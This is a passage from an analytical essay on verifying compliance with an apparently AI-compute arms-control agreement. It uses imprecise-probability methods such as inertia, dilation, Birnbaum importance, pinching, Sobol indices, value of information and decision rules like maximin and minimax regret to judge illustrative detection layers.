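The false-alarm rate is also the easiest of the three to measure, because measuring it doesn't require a violation. The Verifier can run the same equipment at its own data centres, where it knows there is none. If it saw no false alarms in 29 independent trials, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 trials without a false alarm.

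These calculations vary the prior and the detection probability independently, but deterrence links them. A state that expects the regime to catch it is less likely to cheat, so a high detection probability should go with a low prior. Accounting for this link narrows the range after an alarm. If the prior falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.1 as the detection probability rises from 0.32 to 0.88, that range shrinks from 26%–98% to 49%–96%. The range after silence does not narrow, because its highest value already combines a high prior with poor detection and its lowest combines a low prior with good detection. The link is loose, though, because deterrence depends on the other state's own estimate of the detection probability.

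### Inertia: a range too wide to learn from

A Verifier that felt it knew nothing about the other state's intentions might use a prior of 0 to 1 instead of 0.1 to 0.4. The probability of violation would then still range from 0 to 1 after almost any result, a problem known as inertia. Updating leaves a prior of 0 at 0 and a prior of 1 at 1. The updated probability rises continuously with the prior, so the priors between them still produce every value from 0 to 1. The range would narrow only after a result that is impossible under one of the hypotheses, such as no detection by a regime that is certain to catch every violation.

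Leaving the endpoints out of the set of priors does not help, because a high enough prior in the set can still lead to any probability of violation below 100%. With a detection probability of 0.68 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the absence of an alarm divides the odds of a violation by about three. A prior of 96% falls to 89%, and a prior of 99.7% falls only to 99%.

Walley accepted this result. He thought that a range of 0 to 1 was a trivial description of a trivial state of knowledge, and that ranges close to it could still lead to reasonable conclusions. A prior of 0.01 to 0.99, for example, allows slow learning. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, its upper end falls to 0.97 after one silent period and to 0.30 after five, or two and a half years. An upper end of 0.4 would fall to 0.18 after one silent period. The five-period figure also assumes that each period is an independent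 chance to catch the same continuing violation, which would be false if the violator had a permanent way to evade the regime.

Inertia can also affect what a Verifier learns about a layer. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses an example from Joyce (2010) about a coin of unknown bias. If the credal set includes every distribution over the bias, no number of tosses narrows the range of probabilities for heads on the next toss. Joyce was willing to accept this.

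The same thing would happen with staged violations. Suppose whistleblowers expose seven out of 20, as in the earlier example. One common family of distributions over the unknown rate gives the probability that they expose the next one as

(7 + st) / (20 + s),

where t is the detection probability that a member of the set started with, and s is the strength of that opinion, measured as an equivalent number of staged violations. A member with t near 1 and s = 10,000 still gives a probability above 0.99 after the tests, and one with t near 0 still gives a probability below 0.01. If the set puts no limit on s, the tests teach the Verifier nothing.

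Limiting s solves the problem even if t can be anything from 0 to 1. The range before the tests is then 0 to 1, and after them it is 0.32 to 0.41 with s = 2 and 0.18 to 0.68 with s = 20. Learning therefore fails here because the set includes opinions so strong that no realistic number of tests could change them, not because the starting range is wide.

Someone has to choose the limit, and Vallinder argues that supporters of imprecise probabilities have no good way to do so. Their main argument is that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence. If this means that a starting set must include every distribution the evidence has not excluded, including those that evidence barely shifts, then inertia will affect almost every belief. Vallinder sees no good way to avoid this except to let people choose their starting sets largely by personal judgement. This weakens the supporters' case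 against precise Bayesians, whom they criticise for choosing arbitrary numbers.

Vallinder's argument weakens the philosophical case for imprecision more than the case for using it in practice. In this example, an analyst with a credal set has to choose only s, whereas a precise prior also requires a choice of t. The parties can also see how much the result depends on s before they agree on a value. But they could not honestly describe the resulting range as everything the evidence allows.

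Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, responds to inertia differently, arguing that a lack of evidence never makes it right to spread one's belief over the whole range from 0 to 1, partly because doing so can make learning impossible. There may also be independent reasons to exclude the extremes, which would help answer a critic who objected that this argument rejects the full range only because its consequences are inconvenient. Vallinder's example is a friend who loves spicy food and has ordered an extremely hot curry a few times in the past year. A probability of 0.001 that he will have it tonight seems too low and 0.9 too high, although nobody knows the objective chance. A Verifier might similarly exclude very low and very high priors because of a state's record and visible preparations, even if it could not calculate an exact probability.

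Joyce also rejects the idea that a precise belief always requires a known chance. Roger White (2010) had suggested such a principle, under which a person who doesn't know the chance should have a range that covers every chance the evidence leaves open. Joyce's counterexample is an urn of biased coins in which every coin that favours heads has a partner that favours tails to the same degree. A coin drawn at random could have any bias, but its probability of landing heads is exactly 0.5 because the biases balance. So an analyst need not start with a range of 0 to 1 just because every value is possible.

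Another proposal changes the updating rule. It drops members of the set that gave the observed results a very low probability, as well as those that gave them a probability of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to work by Wilson and Cattaneo and says that it needs more development. The rule avoids inertia, but its conclusion depends heavily on an arbitrary cutoff. In the illustrative regime, suppose the prior runs from 0 to 1 and five periods are silent. If the rule drops every member that gave this result less than 1% of the highest probability any member gave it, the upper probability of violation is 43%. With a cutoff of 5%, it is 8%.

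A Verifier should start with a range for the prior probability of violation that excludes 0, 1 and values very close to them, and should give reasons for both ends. If it cannot justify an upper end below 0.99, it should expect to wait years before a lack of detections is strong evidence of compliance.

### Dilation: evidence that widens the range

Inertia leaves a wide range unchanged, whereas dilation widens a range whatever the new evidence turns out to be. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes dilation as a uniform loss of precision.

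In White's example, an observer has no idea whether a claim X is true. Someone who does know takes a fair coin and writes the true statement, either "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. They paint over the coin's original markings so that the observer can't tell which side is heads, and then toss it. It lands with "X" facing up.

Before seeing the result, the observer gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5. Now take a member of the credal set that gives X a probability of x. The coin can show "X" because X is true and it landed heads, with probability x/2, or because X is false and it landed tails, with probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so

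P(heads | "X" showing) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x.

Because x can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads. If the coin had shown "not X", that probability would have been 1 − x, which has the same range. Either way, the observer's probability of heads goes from exactly 0.5 to completely indefinite.

White considers this absurd. Seeing a claim one knows nothing about does not seem to reveal how a coin landed. The observer also knows in advance that the range will be 0 to 1. Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle is, roughly, that people's present beliefs should match what they expect to believe later. White concludes that an observer who reasons this way should already have a range of 0 to 1 for a coin known to be fair.

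Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that the result is relevant for every member of the set except those that give X a probability of exactly 0.5. For example, an observer who was sure of X would know on seeing "X" that the coin had landed heads. If several people with different opinions about X watched the toss, each would end up with a different probability of heads, and the range across the group would widen even though nobody had made a mistake.

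Joyce and others answer the point about reflection by looking at the members of the set instead of the range. A member with x = 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.9 after seeing "X" and 0.1 after seeing "not X". The two results are equally likely, so the average is the original 0.5. The same holds for every other member. The two results produce the same range but different sets of beliefs. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account still leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the principle. Defenders of imprecise probabilities must then give a strong reason to reject the principle or admit that the right beliefs in White's case are precise.

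The reply about individual members explains why the range widens, but it is of limited help to governments that see only the range. Governments may also face dilation in practice. Suppose the illustrative regime had only its chip security features, with a detection probability between 0.05 and 0.95 and a false-alarm rate between 0.01 and 0.10. If the prior is exactly 0.2, the probability of violation is between 1% and 21% if there is no alarm, and between 11% and 96% if there is one. Either result replaces the exact 20% with a much wider range that includes it.

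This happens because an alarm has different implications for different members of the set. At one extreme, the detection probability is 0.05 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10, so an alarm makes a violation less likely. This could occur if a violator had broken the chips' security and made them produce clean records, while an honest state's chips occasionally reported errors. For other members, the features work well and an alarm is strong evidence of cheating.

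Dilation also conflicts with a well-known result that free information is worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld attribute this result to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good. Suppose a Verifier will stay in the agreement only while the upper probability of violation is at most 20%. It would stay if it never read the chips' report but leave after reading it, because the upper probability would then be 21% without an alarm and 96% with one. By its own rule, the Verifier would therefore do better not to read the report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele argue that Good's result partly holds for imprecise probabilities, but it can fail under a cautious rule like this one.

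With a precise prior, this kind of dilation is impossible if the lowest detection probability is above the highest false-alarm rate. An alarm then makes a violation more likely for every member of the set, and silence makes it less likely. The illustrative regime as a whole meets this condition even when the dependence between its layers is unknown, because its lowest detection probability is 0.20 and its highest false-alarm rate is 0.10. Chip features alone narrowly fail it. If testing justified raising the lower end of their detection interval from 0.05 to 0.15, the probability of violation would be at most 19% after silence and at least 27% after an alarm.

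## Which layer's uncertainty drives the conclusion

Testing a verification layer takes time and money, so a Verifier has to decide which layer to study first. In the illustrative regime, uncertainty about whistleblower programmes has the most effect on the range for the whole regime, although their interval is little more than half as wide as the one for chip security features. The chip features have the widest interval, from 0.05 to 0.95, but better knowledge of them alone would hardly narrow the range for the whole regime.

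### Varying one input at a time

The simplest method changes one input and holds the others fixed. The baseline sets every layer at its midpoint and assumes that the layers are independent. This gives a detection probability of 0.854 on route A (misusing a declared data centre) and 0.675 on route B (building a hidden one). The regime's detection probability is the smaller of the two, because a rational violator takes the route where detection is less likely.

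If national intelligence moves from 0.30 to 0.70, route B's detection probability rises from 0.545 to 0.805, and the regime's rises by the same 0.26. Moving the whistleblower programme from 0.10 to 0.60 changes the regime's detection probability by 0.25. Moving either the chip features or the network taps across its whole interval does not change it.

The two zeros arise because chip features and taps protect only route A, which has the higher detection probability at the midpoints. Even if the taps never caught anything, route A's detection probability would be 0.675, the same as route B's. If the chip features never caught anything, it would be 0.71. A violator would not gain by switching to route A in either case.

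But if the chip features and the taps were both at their lower ends, route A's detection probability would fall to 0.51, and the violator would switch to route A. An analyst who moves one input at a time never tries that combination. Repeating the exercise from other starting points helps find such combinations.

| Change in the regime's detection probability (illustrative, independent layers) | Other layers at their lower ends | Other layers at their midpoints | Other layers at their upper ends |
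|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features, 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Network taps, 0.20 to 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Whistleblower programmes, 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| National intelligence, 0.30 to 0.70 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

When the other layers are at their lower ends, route A is the weaker route, so better intelligence makes no difference. Better chip features raise the result by only 0.05, because route B becomes the weaker one once route A's detection probability passes 0.37. Whistleblowers affect the result from every starting point because they cover both routes.

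### Birnbaum importance

Reliability engineers have a standard measure of how much one component matters to a system, which Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, defines it in three ways, which agree when the components are independent:

- the rate at which the system's reliability rises as the component's reliability rises
- the system's reliability when the component is certain to work, minus its reliability when the component is certain to fail
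- the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the system works if this component works and fails if it does not.

On route B, whistleblowers are critical when the intelligence agencies miss the violation, so their importance is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Intelligence is critical when the whistleblowers miss it, so its importance is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Multiplying each importance by the width of the layer's interval gives 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 for whistleblowers and 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26 for intelligence, the same changes as before.

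The layers on one route form a parallel system, which works if any component works, since any layer can catch the violation. The most reliable component of a parallel system has the highest importance, so intelligence, the stronger layer on route B, has the higher importance there. The two routes are more like a series system, which works only if every component works, because a violator needs a gap in only one of them. In a series system, the least reliable component has the highest importance. The weakest-route rule is more extreme than an ordinary series system, since small improvements to the stronger route have no effect.

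Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating each component's importance, and then spending most of the effort on good data for the important ones, since better data on a component of very low importance may be a waste of time. This advice is sensible when the rough estimates are close to right. In the illustrative regime, the chip features and taps have zero importance at the midpoints, so the advice would lead the Verifier to ignore them, even though the regime's lowest possible detection probability occurs on the route they protect.

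Birnbaum's measure also does not depend on a component's own reliability, so it does not show how much the component could improve. A related measure, the improvement potential, compares the present system with one in which the component is perfect. Within route B, the two layers have the same improvement potential, because making either perfect would raise the route's detection probability to 1. They differ for the whole regime, where perfect intelligence would raise the detection probability from 0.68 to only 0.85, at which point route A would be the weaker route. A perfect whistleblower programme would raise the regime's detection probability to 1.

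Miziuła and Navarro show in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* that the definitions stop agreeing when components tend to fail together, and that a component's importance can then depend on the pattern of dependence. Suppose that on route B the intelligence agencies catch every violation that the whistleblowers catch, and some others. A slightly better whistleblower programme might then add nothing, which would make the programme's importance 0 under the rate-of-change definition. But replacing a useless programme with a perfect one would still raise the detection probability from 0.50 to 1, a difference of 0.50. A third definition, closer to Birnbaum's original, compares cases in which the whistleblowers actually caught the violation with cases in which they missed it. The detection probability is 1 when they caught it and 0.23 when they missed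 it, a difference of 0.77.

Each of the three numbers is the answer to a reasonable question. The 0 is relevant to whether to increase the programme's budget slightly, and the 0.50 to whether to have a programme at all. The 0.77 mostly reflects that the agencies often miss violations that the whistleblowers missed.

### Pinching

Pinching means replacing an uncertain input with a precise value to see how much the range of the result shrinks. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, measure the effect as

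reduction = 100% × (1 − uncertainty after pinching / uncertainty before).

Uncertainty is measured here by the width of the range. If the layers are independent, the illustrative regime's detection probability lies between 0.316 and 0.88, a width of 0.564. Fixing the whistleblower layer's detection probability at 0.35 narrows the range to 0.506 to 0.805, a width of 0.299, which is 47% smaller (1 − 0.299/0.564).

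| Layer fixed at its midpoint (illustrative) | Range if layers are independent | Reduction | Range if dependence is unknown | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 to 0.88 | | 0.20 to 1 | |
| Whistleblower programmes | 0.51 to 0.81 | 47% | 0.35 to 1 | 19% |
| National intelligence | 0.32 to 0.80 | 14% | 0.20 to 1 | 0% |
| Chip security features | 0.37 to 0.88 | 10% | 0.30 to 1 | 13% |
| Network taps | 0.37 to 0.88 | 10% | 0.30 to 1 | 13% |

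Under independence, the lowest detection probability comes from route A and the highest from route B. Knowing more about intelligence lowers the top of the range but not the bottom. Knowing more about the chip features leaves the top unchanged and raises the bottom only from 0.32 to 0.37, where route B becomes the weaker route. The whistleblower layer matters most because both routes share it, so it alone affects both ends of the range. The widest input interval therefore matters least, along with the interval for the taps.

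Intelligence drops from second place to last when the dependence between layers is unknown, because the Verifier can then count only on the best layer on each route. At the lower ends of the intervals, that layer is the taps on route A, at 0.20, and intelligence on route B, at 0.30. Fixing intelligence at 0.50 strengthens route B, but route A is still weaker, so the bottom of the range does not rise. The top does not fall either, because the detection rates on route B can still add up to 1.

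#### Dependence as an input

Since the ranking changes with the assumption about dependence, that assumption needs testing too. An analyst can pinch dependence like any other input, by replacing "unknown" with a specific pattern. If the Verifier learned that the layers were independent, the range would shrink from 0.20–1 to 0.32–0.88, a reduction of 30%. Learning that the whistleblowers' detection probability is exactly 0.35 would shrink the range less, by 19%.

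Other patterns would give different reductions. If the layers overlapped as much as possible, the range would be 0.20 to 0.70, a reduction of 38%. If they caught each other's misses as much as possible, the range would be 0.35 to 1, a reduction of 19%.

When Ferson and Tucker added two uncertain quantities, they found that the dependence between the quantities mattered about as much as the quantities themselves. Assuming independence, instead of leaving the dependence unknown, reduced the uncertainty about the total by 30.5%, while giving either quantity a precise distribution reduced it by 32.8%. For the illustrative regime, this is a reason to test several layers together rather than each one separately.

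#### The value pinched to

The midpoint, 0.35, is an arbitrary choice because the true value could be anywhere in the interval. Fixing the whistleblower layer's detection probability at 0.10 narrows the regime's range by only 27%, while fixing it at 0.60 narrows the range by 67%. A better whistleblower programme leaves fewer violations for the other layers to catch or miss, so uncertainty about those layers matters less.

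| Smallest and largest reduction over all values in the layer's interval (illustrative) | Independent layers | Unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | 27% to 67% | 13% to 50% |
| National intelligence | 0% to 28% | 0% to 13% |
| Chip security features | 0% to 10% | 0% to 13% |
| Network taps | 0% to 10% | 0% to 13% |

Whistleblowers rank first in almost every case. Assuming the layers are independent, intelligence could rank above whistleblowers only if its detection probability were close to 0.30 and theirs were close to 0.10. The order of the other three layers is much less certain.

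Ferson and Tucker report a similar pattern in their main case study of the masonry facing that protects a dike from waves. They calculated the dike's margin of safety from six uncertain inputs, including a factor for the analysts' doubts about the formula itself. Fixing this factor reduced the uncertainty by 53%, or by 41% to 60% depending on the value chosen. Wave height came next, at 23% (15% to 30%), followed by the thickness of the blocks, at 10% (9.2% to 11%). The order of these top three inputs is reliable because their ranges do not overlap, but the ranges for the bottom three do.

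Their case study also shows why the rate of change and the effect of pinching can rank inputs differently. The margin of safety responded most strongly to the steepness of the waves, yet pinching the steepness reduced the uncertainty least, by 3.6%, because its distribution was already fairly well known. The rate of change is more useful for deciding which inputs to alter, while pinching is more useful for deciding which ones to study.

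#### Learning about several layers together

The reductions in the first pinching table add up to 81% under independence. They need not add up to 100%, because the layers interact. Ferson and Tucker give a simple example in which the total is more than 100%. Three numbers each lie between 0 and 2, so their product lies between 0 and 8. Fixing any one of them at 1 halves that range, to between 0 and 4, so the three reductions add up to 150%. With ten such numbers, each reduction would still be 50%.

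Pinching several layers at once shows how they interact in the illustrative regime. Fixing both chip features and taps at their midpoints reduces the range by 10%, the same as fixing either one alone, because route B limits the benefit. Fixing both chip features and intelligence reduces it by 56%, far more than the sum of their separate reductions, because it raises the lower bound on both routes. A Verifier that couldn't learn anything about whistleblowers could therefore do just as well by studying one layer on each route.

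Fixing whistleblowers, intelligence and chip features at their midpoints leaves no uncertainty in the regime's detection probability, which is then 0.675 whatever the taps can do. Fixing taps instead of chip features has the same effect, so the Verifier would never need to study both taps and chip features.

#### Pinching to a narrower interval

Ferson and Tucker list four ways to pinch an input: to a single value, to a precise distribution, to an interval that contains one fixed but unknown value, or to a less uncertain version of the original input. The last is usually the most realistic, because real tests do not reveal an exact detection probability.

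For example, replacing the whistleblowers' interval of 0.10 to 0.60 with the earlier confidence interval from 20 staged violations, 0.15 to 0.59, reduces the width of the regime's range by less than a tenth. The interval from 200 staged violations, 0.28 to 0.42, reduces it by about a third. To get the 47% reduction from the midpoint pinch, the Verifier would need an unlimited number of tests in which whistleblowers exposed 35% of the violations. Even the smaller reductions assume that the confidence interval contains the true probability.

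### Sobol indices

Many analysts prefer to rank inputs by how much of the variance in the result each one explains. The usual measure is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an input X and a result Y, the first-order index is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

The first-order index of an input X is the share of the variance that X explains on its own. To calculate it, an analyst fixes X at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for every value of X. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance. If the inputs are independent, the first-order indices and the indices for interactions add up to 1, so they are easy to present as percentages.

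The calculation needs a probability distribution for every input and an assumption about how the inputs depend on each other. If the two detection rates for route B of the illustrative regime are independent and uniform over their intervals, the intelligence rate explains 51% of the variance, the whistleblower rate 47%, and their interaction the remaining 2%.

The intervals do not justify the uniform distributions, however. They are equally consistent with a whistleblower programme that either works well or hardly works, with a rate equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.60. Whistleblowers would then explain 71% of the variance and intelligence 25%. If intelligence instead had a rate equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.70, it would explain 74% and whistleblowers 23%. Which layer ranks first therefore depends on the choice of distribution, and there is no evidence for that choice.

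An assumption about dependence can change the indices just as much. Suppose both rates depend on how loyal the violator's staff are, so that the two rates are always at the same relative position in their intervals. Learning one rate then reveals the other, so each layer alone explains 100% of the variance. The indices add up to 200% and no longer help to choose between the layers.

Iskandar warns that basing a calculation on a single joint probability model can make the result look more precise than it is when the evidence for that model is weak. Sobol indices have this problem because they require such a model. Under deep uncertainty, analysts don't agree on a single model, so an analyst who calculates the indices anyway should repeat the calculation with several models. If the same layer ranks first every time, the ranking may be informative.

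Ferson and Tucker also argue that, even when the distributions are well known, variance is often a poor measure of uncertainty if the concern is an extreme outcome or a critical threshold. In the addition example, the benefit of making a distribution precise depended on how poorly the analysts knew it, not on how much the quantity varied. One quantity had a variance of 1 and the other about 0.08, but when the two were independent, making either distribution precise reduced the uncertainty about the total by 47%.

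Ferson and Tucker use the name "anova myth", after analysis of variance, for the belief that every kind of uncertainty divides into shares as variance does. One analyst had argued that at most ten inputs could be influential, because no more than ten can each contribute at least 10% of the total. Ferson and Tucker respond with the example of the United States Senate, where any of the hundred senators can delay a bill by filibuster, so all hundred are influential if influence means the ability to block legislation. A violator's choice of route is somewhat similar, since a serious enough failure on either route can defeat the regime.

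### Value of information

Pinching measures how much a range would shrink, but a narrower range is useful only if it helps someone decide. Value-of-information analysis measures how much the decision would improve by comparing choosing now with choosing after the uncertainty is resolved.

Suppose a government must decide whether to rely on the illustrative regime. Relying on it is worth 1 if the regime deters cheating and −3 if it does not, and refusing is worth 0. If the regime deters cheating with probability q, relying on it has an expected value of q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3, so the government should rely on it if q is above 0.75.

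If q is 0.90, the government relies on the regime and expects 0.60. With perfect information, it would rely on the regime only when doing so was right and would expect 0.90. The information is therefore worth 0.30. In general,

expected value of perfect information = E[best payoff in each case] − best expected payoff now.

The same comparison applies to less than perfect information. The expected value of partial perfect information is the expected gain from learning one input exactly, such as the detection probability of the taps. The expected value of sample information is the expected gain from a particular study, such as one that stages 20 violations. The study is worthwhile if that gain exceeds its cost.

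#### Results that would change the decision

A test has no value if its result would not change the government's choice. We keep q = 0.90 and consider two tests that a regime can pass or fail.

| Illustrative test | Chance that a regime that deters passes | Chance that a regime that does not deter passes | Probability of deterrence after a pass | Probability of deterrence after a fail | Value of the test |
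|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.075 |
| Weak test | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0 |

If the regime failed the strong test, the probability of deterrence would fall below 0.75 and the government would not rely on the regime. The test is worth 0.075, a quarter of the value of perfect information. Failing the weak test would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.82, but the government would still rely on the regime, so the weak test is worth nothing for this decision.

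This depends on the starting probability. If q were 0.75, the weak test would be worth 0.15, because the government would be undecided and even weak evidence would settle its decision. A government that knows only a range for q may therefore be unable to tell whether the weak test has any value.

#### When the starting probability is a range

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, extends the method to credal sets and distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse. The fixed-measure envelope is the range of ordinary values of information, calculated separately for each distribution in the set. It shows whether the case for a study depends on which distribution the analyst chose. The rule-specific value is the benefit of the information to someone who follows a stated rule for deciding with a set of distributions.

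If the evidence allows any q between 0.50 and 0.95, perfect information is worth 0.50 at the lower end, 0.75 at q = 0.75, and 0.15 at the upper end. The envelope therefore runs from 0.15 to 0.75, and an analyst who checked only the two ends would miss its highest point. Iskandar proves that the lowest value of perfect information always occurs at one of the distributions that generate the set, whereas the highest may occur at a mixture of them. The value tends to be highest where the options are evenly matched, because a choice made without the information is most likely to be wrong there.

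His main example is a standard model of treatment for the side effects of chemotherapy. Doctors can provide standard care or add a drug that reduces the number of patients who need hospital treatment. Three views of the drug's effect, two estimates of the baseline risk and two estimates of the death rate in hospital give 12 distributions. The credal set contains these and all their mixtures.

Under the reference distribution, the drug is better by about £150 per patient and perfect information is worth about £329. Across the set, perfect information is worth between £84 and £514. Allowing mixtures has a large effect on the upper end. The £514 comes from a mixture of two distributions, under which the treatments are equally good. If the 12 original distributions were separate scenarios that could not be mixed, the upper end would be £349, the highest value among them.

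The preferred treatment also changes within the set. Distributions that use only the trial evidence favour the drug, and those that discount it favour standard care. Reporting only the £329 would hide that the recommendation is uncertain.

| Value at which information becomes worth buying, per patient | Using the reference distribution only | Using the whole credal set |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | worth buying | worth buying under every distribution |
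| £250 | worth buying | depends on the distribution |
| £800 | not worth buying | not worth buying under any distribution |

Iskandar calculates the rule-specific value with a cautious rule that ranks each option by its lowest expected payoff across the set. Perfect information raises this payoff by about £189 per patient. That figure lies within the envelope, but values under this rule can fall outside it. Suppose that one option gains 1 in the first of two situations and loses 1 in the second, that another option does the reverse, and that nothing is known about which situation is more likely. Either option could have an expected payoff as low as −1, while perfect information guarantees 1, so the information is worth 2 under the cautious rule. No single distribution gives it a value above 1. If the decision-maker can choose by tossing a coin, the guaranteed expected payoff without information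 rises to 0, and the information is then worth only 1 under the cautious rule.

He also proves that information never has a negative value under the cautious rule if the decision-maker can commit in advance to a response to each result, including ignoring it. The Verifier in the earlier example would do better not to read the chips' report because it makes no such commitment and decides afresh after reading. Deciding in advance what to do after each test result avoids this problem and shows whether any result would change the decision.

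#### Which tests could matter in the illustrative regime

Suppose the Verifier will rely on the illustrative regime only if the lower end of the regime's detection probability reaches the deterrence threshold. Suppose also that a perfect test reveals one layer's exact detection probability, while the Verifier still knows only the original intervals for the other layers. The next table shows how high the tested layer's probability would have to be to meet the condition for two of the thresholds calculated earlier, 0.25 and 0.50.

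| Threshold and dependence (illustrative) | Chip features | Network taps | Whistleblowers | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, independent layers | already met | already met | already met | already met |
| 0.25, unknown dependence | 0.25 or more | 0.25 or more | 0.25 or more | no result is enough |
| 0.50, independent layers | no result is enough | no result is enough | about 0.34 or more | no result is enough |
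| 0.50, unknown dependence | no result is enough | no result is enough | 0.50 or more | no result is enough |

In the top row, no test is worth running, because no detection probability within the intervals could take the regime below the threshold. In the second row, the Verifier could settle the question by showing that the taps catch at least 25% of violations, only slightly above their current lower limit of 20%. That might be much easier than measuring their detection probability precisely. At the higher threshold, only better information about whistleblowers could settle the question by itself.

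Testing intelligence alone would not change the decision in any row, even though intelligence had the largest effect when inputs varied one at a time from their midpoints. Testing it with another layer could still be worthwhile. With independent layers and a threshold of 0.50, the Verifier could rely on the regime if it learned that intelligence catches at least 45% of violations and chip features at least 31%, but neither finding would be enough alone.

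## Deciding when only a range is known

Even after every test it can run, a government may know a regime's detection probability only as a range when it has to decide whether to sign an agreement. Several rules exist for making decisions with a range, and they can lead to different choices on the same evidence because they reflect different attitudes to risk.

### One choice and three options

Suppose a government expects the other side to attempt a violation and can sign a broad agreement, a narrow one, or neither. The broad agreement gains it 60 if the regime detects the violation in time and costs it 60 if the regime misses it. The narrow agreement, which asks less of everyone, gains it 16 or costs it 4. These payoffs are invented and their unit is arbitrary. If p is the detection probability, the expected values are

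broad agreement: 60p − 60(1 − p) = 120p − 60

narrow agreement: 16p − 4(1 − p) = 20p − 4

no agreement: 0.

The narrow agreement is better than none if p is above 0.20, and the broad agreement is better than the narrow one if p is above 0.56. For the illustrative regime with independent layers, p is between 0.32 and 0.88, so the government can be sure that the narrow agreement is better than none, but it can't tell which of the two agreements is better.

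The usual method is to maximise expected value using a point estimate. At 0.675, the broad agreement is worth 21 and the narrow one 9.5, so the government signs the broad one. At 0.55, the broad agreement is worth 6 and the narrow one 7, so it would sign the narrow one. When only a range is known, any single estimate has to be picked arbitrarily, and it then determines the decision. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, shows this with bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet is best if the probability is below 40%, another if it is between 40% and 67%, and a third if it is higher.

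The example uses the same p for both agreements. Troffaes calls this assumption act-state independence, meaning that the uncertain quantity does not depend on the option chosen. It may fail in practice, because a violator has more to gain from cheating on a broad agreement and so has more reason to prepare well.

### Worst cases and regrets

Γ-maximin ranks options by their lowest expected value across a set of distributions, which is often written Γ. Iskandar used this cautious rule to value information. The lowest expected value is −21.6 for the broad agreement, 2.4 for the narrow one, and 0 for no agreement, so the government signs the narrow agreement. Troffaes compares the rule to a game against nature, in which nature picks the distribution that is worst for the player.

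This pessimism is more reasonable in arms control than in a bet on a coin, because arms control has a real opponent. But 0.32 is already the figure for a violator who takes the weaker route. The remaining uncertainty is about how good the layers are, which a violator can only partly influence.

The rule suits a decision-maker who needs a guarantee. Iskandar gives the example of a regulator who requires a conclusion that holds under every distribution the evidence allows, but warns that the rule can be too conservative when the set of distributions is broad or contains extreme members. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case for either agreement would be a certain miss, and the government would sign neither. The rule also ignores everything except the worst case, so the government would still choose the narrow agreement if the broad one were worth ten times as much at p = 0.88.

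An optimist could use Γ-maximax, which ranks options by their highest expected value, and would sign the broad agreement because its highest value is 45.6. A weighted rule falls between these extremes by averaging each option's lowest and highest values. With equal weights, the broad agreement scores 12 and the narrow one 8. The government switches to the narrow agreement once it puts more than 4/7 of the weight on the lowest value. Iskandar says that the justification for the weight must come from the context of the decision.

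An option's regret at a given p is how far its expected value falls below that of the best option at that p. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret over the range of p is smallest.

| Option (illustrative) | Regret if p = 0.32 | Regret if p = 0.88 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agreement | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Narrow agreement | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| No agreement | 2.4 | 45.6 | 45.6 |

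A government that follows this rule signs the broad agreement. It gives a missed opportunity the same weight as a loss of equal size, whereas under maximin it would give no weight to the opportunity it misses by signing the narrow agreement. An official who expects blame for a failed agreement, but not for one that was too modest, would probably find maximin more natural.

Minimax regret depends on both ends of the range, so it also depends on assumptions that may have seemed harmless when an analyst made them. The next table applies minimax regret to the three ranges calculated earlier under different assumptions about how the layers depend on each other.

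| Assumption about the layers (illustrative) | Range for p | Largest regret, broad | Largest regret, narrow | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.32 to 0.88 | 24 | 32 | Broad |
| Misses tend to occur together | 0.20 to 0.88 | 36 | 32 | Narrow |
| Unknown dependence | 0.20 to 1 | 36 | 44 | Broad |

Only the upper end of the range changes between the last two rows. Allowing for the possibility that the layers cover for each other's failures raises the maximum regret from choosing the narrow agreement, so under minimax regret a government that knows less about dependence signs the broad agreement. This happens because minimax regret gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range when two options depend on a single probability, as these do. The midpoints are 0.60, 0.54 and 0.60, and the broad agreement is better above 0.56. Maximin does not favour the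 broad agreement in any row. With a lower end of 0.20, the narrow agreement and no agreement tie at 0.

Under minimax regret, a new option can also change the ranking of the old ones. Suppose the government could instead stay out of any agreement and build defences that are worth 30 if a violation goes undetected and nothing otherwise. Their expected value is 30 − 30p, which is 20.4 at p = 0.32, so the largest regret of the broad agreement rises to 42. The largest regret of the defences is also 42, and that of the narrow agreement is still 32. Adding the defences, which the government does not choose, makes it switch from the broad agreement to the narrow one. A negotiator could exploit this by adding proposals to the agenda.

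### Rules that leave several options open

Other rules reject the options that the evidence rules out and leave the rest. They treat the remaining choice as one that the evidence cannot settle. Troffaes compares three such rules:

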